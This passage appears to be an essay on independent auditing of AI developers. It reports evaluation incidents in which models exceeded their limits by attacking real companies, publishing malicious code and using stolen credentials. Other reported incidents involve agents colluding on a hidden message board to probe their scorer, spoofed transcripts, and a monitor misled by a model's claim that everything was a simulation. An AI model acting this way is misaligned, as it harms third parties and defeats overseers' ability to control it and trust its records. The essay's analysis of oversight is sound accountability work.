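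- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website name matched that of the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. In about an hour, 15 real systems installed and ran it, and the model used a password or key from one of them to get further into a security company's systems.
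- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Each model's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left the connection open.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By August 31, it also blamed the models' tendency to explain away evidence that the targets were real and their willingness to do harm to finish a task. It examined both faults more closely in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), where it admitted that in July it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Its testing before release had not led it to expect misbehavior this severe.

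Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a conclusion less flattering than its first. But it reached both conclusions itself, and for about a month readers had only the first.

### Who checked the testers

The contractor Irregular had built all the test environments involved. Neither Irregular nor Anthropic knew that the internet connection was open, and Anthropic attributes the mistake to a misunderstanding between them. The July and August disclosures name no person or team at either company responsible for confirming that the environments were sealed. They list checks that would have helped: testing every route to the internet beforehand, watching the runs live, and reading the records more thoroughly afterward. In August Anthropic added that it had monitored some high-risk tests live but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of records afterward. It named tests run by third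 parties as the biggest omission.

This looks like the gap that Schuett expects the three lines to close, where two groups each assume the other is handling a risk. An internal auditor might have found it by asking for a list of everyone testing unreleased models and then asking who checked each tester's setup. That is easier to see in hindsight, and an auditor in 2025 would probably have worried more about models reaching customers than about models reaching the internet from a test.

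Neither of the two affected organizations that Anthropic had managed to contact by July 30 had noticed the intrusion.

Preparing for an outside investigation by METR helped Anthropic find an incident that nobody had noticed for at least six months. In August, while collecting records to share with METR, the company found a batch that its first search had missed, which included this fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. Their agreement gives METR eight weeks to investigate, which the two can extend. METR also has access to records from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information.

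The September assessment also tested whether Anthropic's newer monitors would have caught the incidents. One monitor, an AI model that reads records afterward, flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions. When it was given only the actions and their results, without Mythos 5's written reasoning, it flagged about 50 percent. Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that everything was a simulation, and the monitor accepted this. A risk manager who reads the builders' explanation before looking at the raw results can be misled in a similar way.

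The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* summarizes the summer's reporting as three breaches at three labs that shared a vendor, and concludes that the problem lies in the supply chain for evaluations. If so, hiring an outside tester did not give these developers independence in the engineering sense, because one contractor's mistake could affect them all.

A tester with no commercial interest in a launch can also cause harm. On August 4, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access for the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to press a real developer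 to approve malicious code.

The institute and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested. They disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because the models were aware of being tested. A disagreement like this is useful to the public, which would never have heard of it if only one of them had done the testing.

Anthropic now asks every organization that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of rules. Testers must normally seal the environment off from the internet and verify this before each evaluation, tell the model which targets are off limits, and have a monitor watch the run and end it if the model strays. The rules are sensible, but they make the developer a supervisor of its own evaluators. A company that disliked an evaluator's findings could cite inadequate security as a pretext for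 rejecting the evaluator. An industry body or a government could instead set the rules and decide who meets them.

### Outside evaluators with employee access

On October 15, 2026, more than two months before the White House accord's December deadline for hiring an external auditor, Anthropic announced that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. It mentioned the accord's promise of outside auditors or evaluators as background. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. Hiring METR does not meet the accord's separate commitments to an internal team and a board committee.

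Six METR employees have desks and company equipment in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive findings from what they publish.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers who have a family or romantic relationship with anyone at the company, or who share a home with them, but it does not mention friends.

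The objection about staff numbers is hard to answer. Six people can read very few of a company's hundreds of millions of test and training records, so they depend on the company's tools and on knowing what to ask for.

METR has not approved everything it has reviewed. In a review published in May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of a later report for METR. Anthropic had the right to veto or censor this review but removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions.

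That review was based only on the report. Anthropic censored more once METR had much better access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable worry. METR could disclose the removals and which findings depended on the removed evidence.

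The public therefore has to trust METR more as METR sees more secret evidence. This may still be worthwhile, because evaluators who see secret evidence and publish a short conclusion are probably more useful than those who publish everything about a document the company wrote for them. But this reliance on trust makes METR's independence more important just as its staff start working in the company's offices, and nobody yet knows how candid METR will be after a year there.

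METR also spent six days at OpenAI in August 2026 investigating the attack on Hugging Face, and took no payment, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. About 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorized message board, and 700 of them took part in the attack. METR concluded that those 700 wanted to learn how the program that scored their test worked. It also found that 7 percent of the transcripts it examined were spoofed.

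The fake transcripts are a problem for every kind of auditor, because the systems being tested at an AI developer may now write some of the evidence. The invented company's internal auditors found the lowered pass marks by comparing old records, which works only if the records are genuine.

### Four levels of outside audit

After leaving OpenAI, Brundage founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI developers. It launched in January 2026, at the same time as Brundage and 47 co-authors published *Frontier AI Auditing*. The paper defines such an audit as one in which a third party rigorously verifies a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would need deep, secure access to information that the developer does not publish.

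*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", with higher levels justifying more confidence in the findings. They range from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification that can withstand deception. The paper recommends Level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI. According to Fortune (2026), this level involves some outside testing with limited access, much like the evaluations that developers already use.

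The baseline would thus mostly affect companies that do not already hire outside testers. METR's arrangement with Anthropic goes further than Level 1 in one respect, since its access is ongoing. But ongoing access alone does not protect against deception. METR would also need a way to verify that the records were complete and genuine. The missed batch at Anthropic and the spoofed transcripts at OpenAI show how even an honest company could fail to provide such records.

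Besides the models themselves, the proposed audits would examine how a company uses its models internally, protects its information and makes decisions about safety. An auditor could then find out whether executives usually follow their safety advisers, which no test of a model can show.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, maintains that outside assessments can complement internal safety processes but do not replace them. It represents companies that would rather not hand their safety decisions to outsiders, but the incidents support its claim. METR could not have asked for records that Anthropic did not know it had missed. An internal audit team could keep its own list of test environments, contractors and records, and an outside auditor could check the company's files against it. The team could also read the evidence that the company removes from published reviews and tell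 the board whether the removals were fair.

Unlike internal auditors, outside auditors can publish their findings and compare companies. Such comparisons might show that several developers use the same contractor. Outside auditors could also check whether the internal auditors are as independent as the company claims.

The public currently knows little about reporting lines inside these companies. Anthropic's policy is among the more detailed, but readers cannot tell from it whether the Responsible Scaling Officer's pay depends on revenue. The EU's AI Office has somewhat more information, because companies that signed the code's safety chapter must give it their unredacted frameworks. Meta did not sign.

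A developer could publish much of what outsiders would need to know without helping a competitor train a better model. For example, it could disclose who sets its evaluators' pay, how many days they had with each model, and how often executives rejected their advice.
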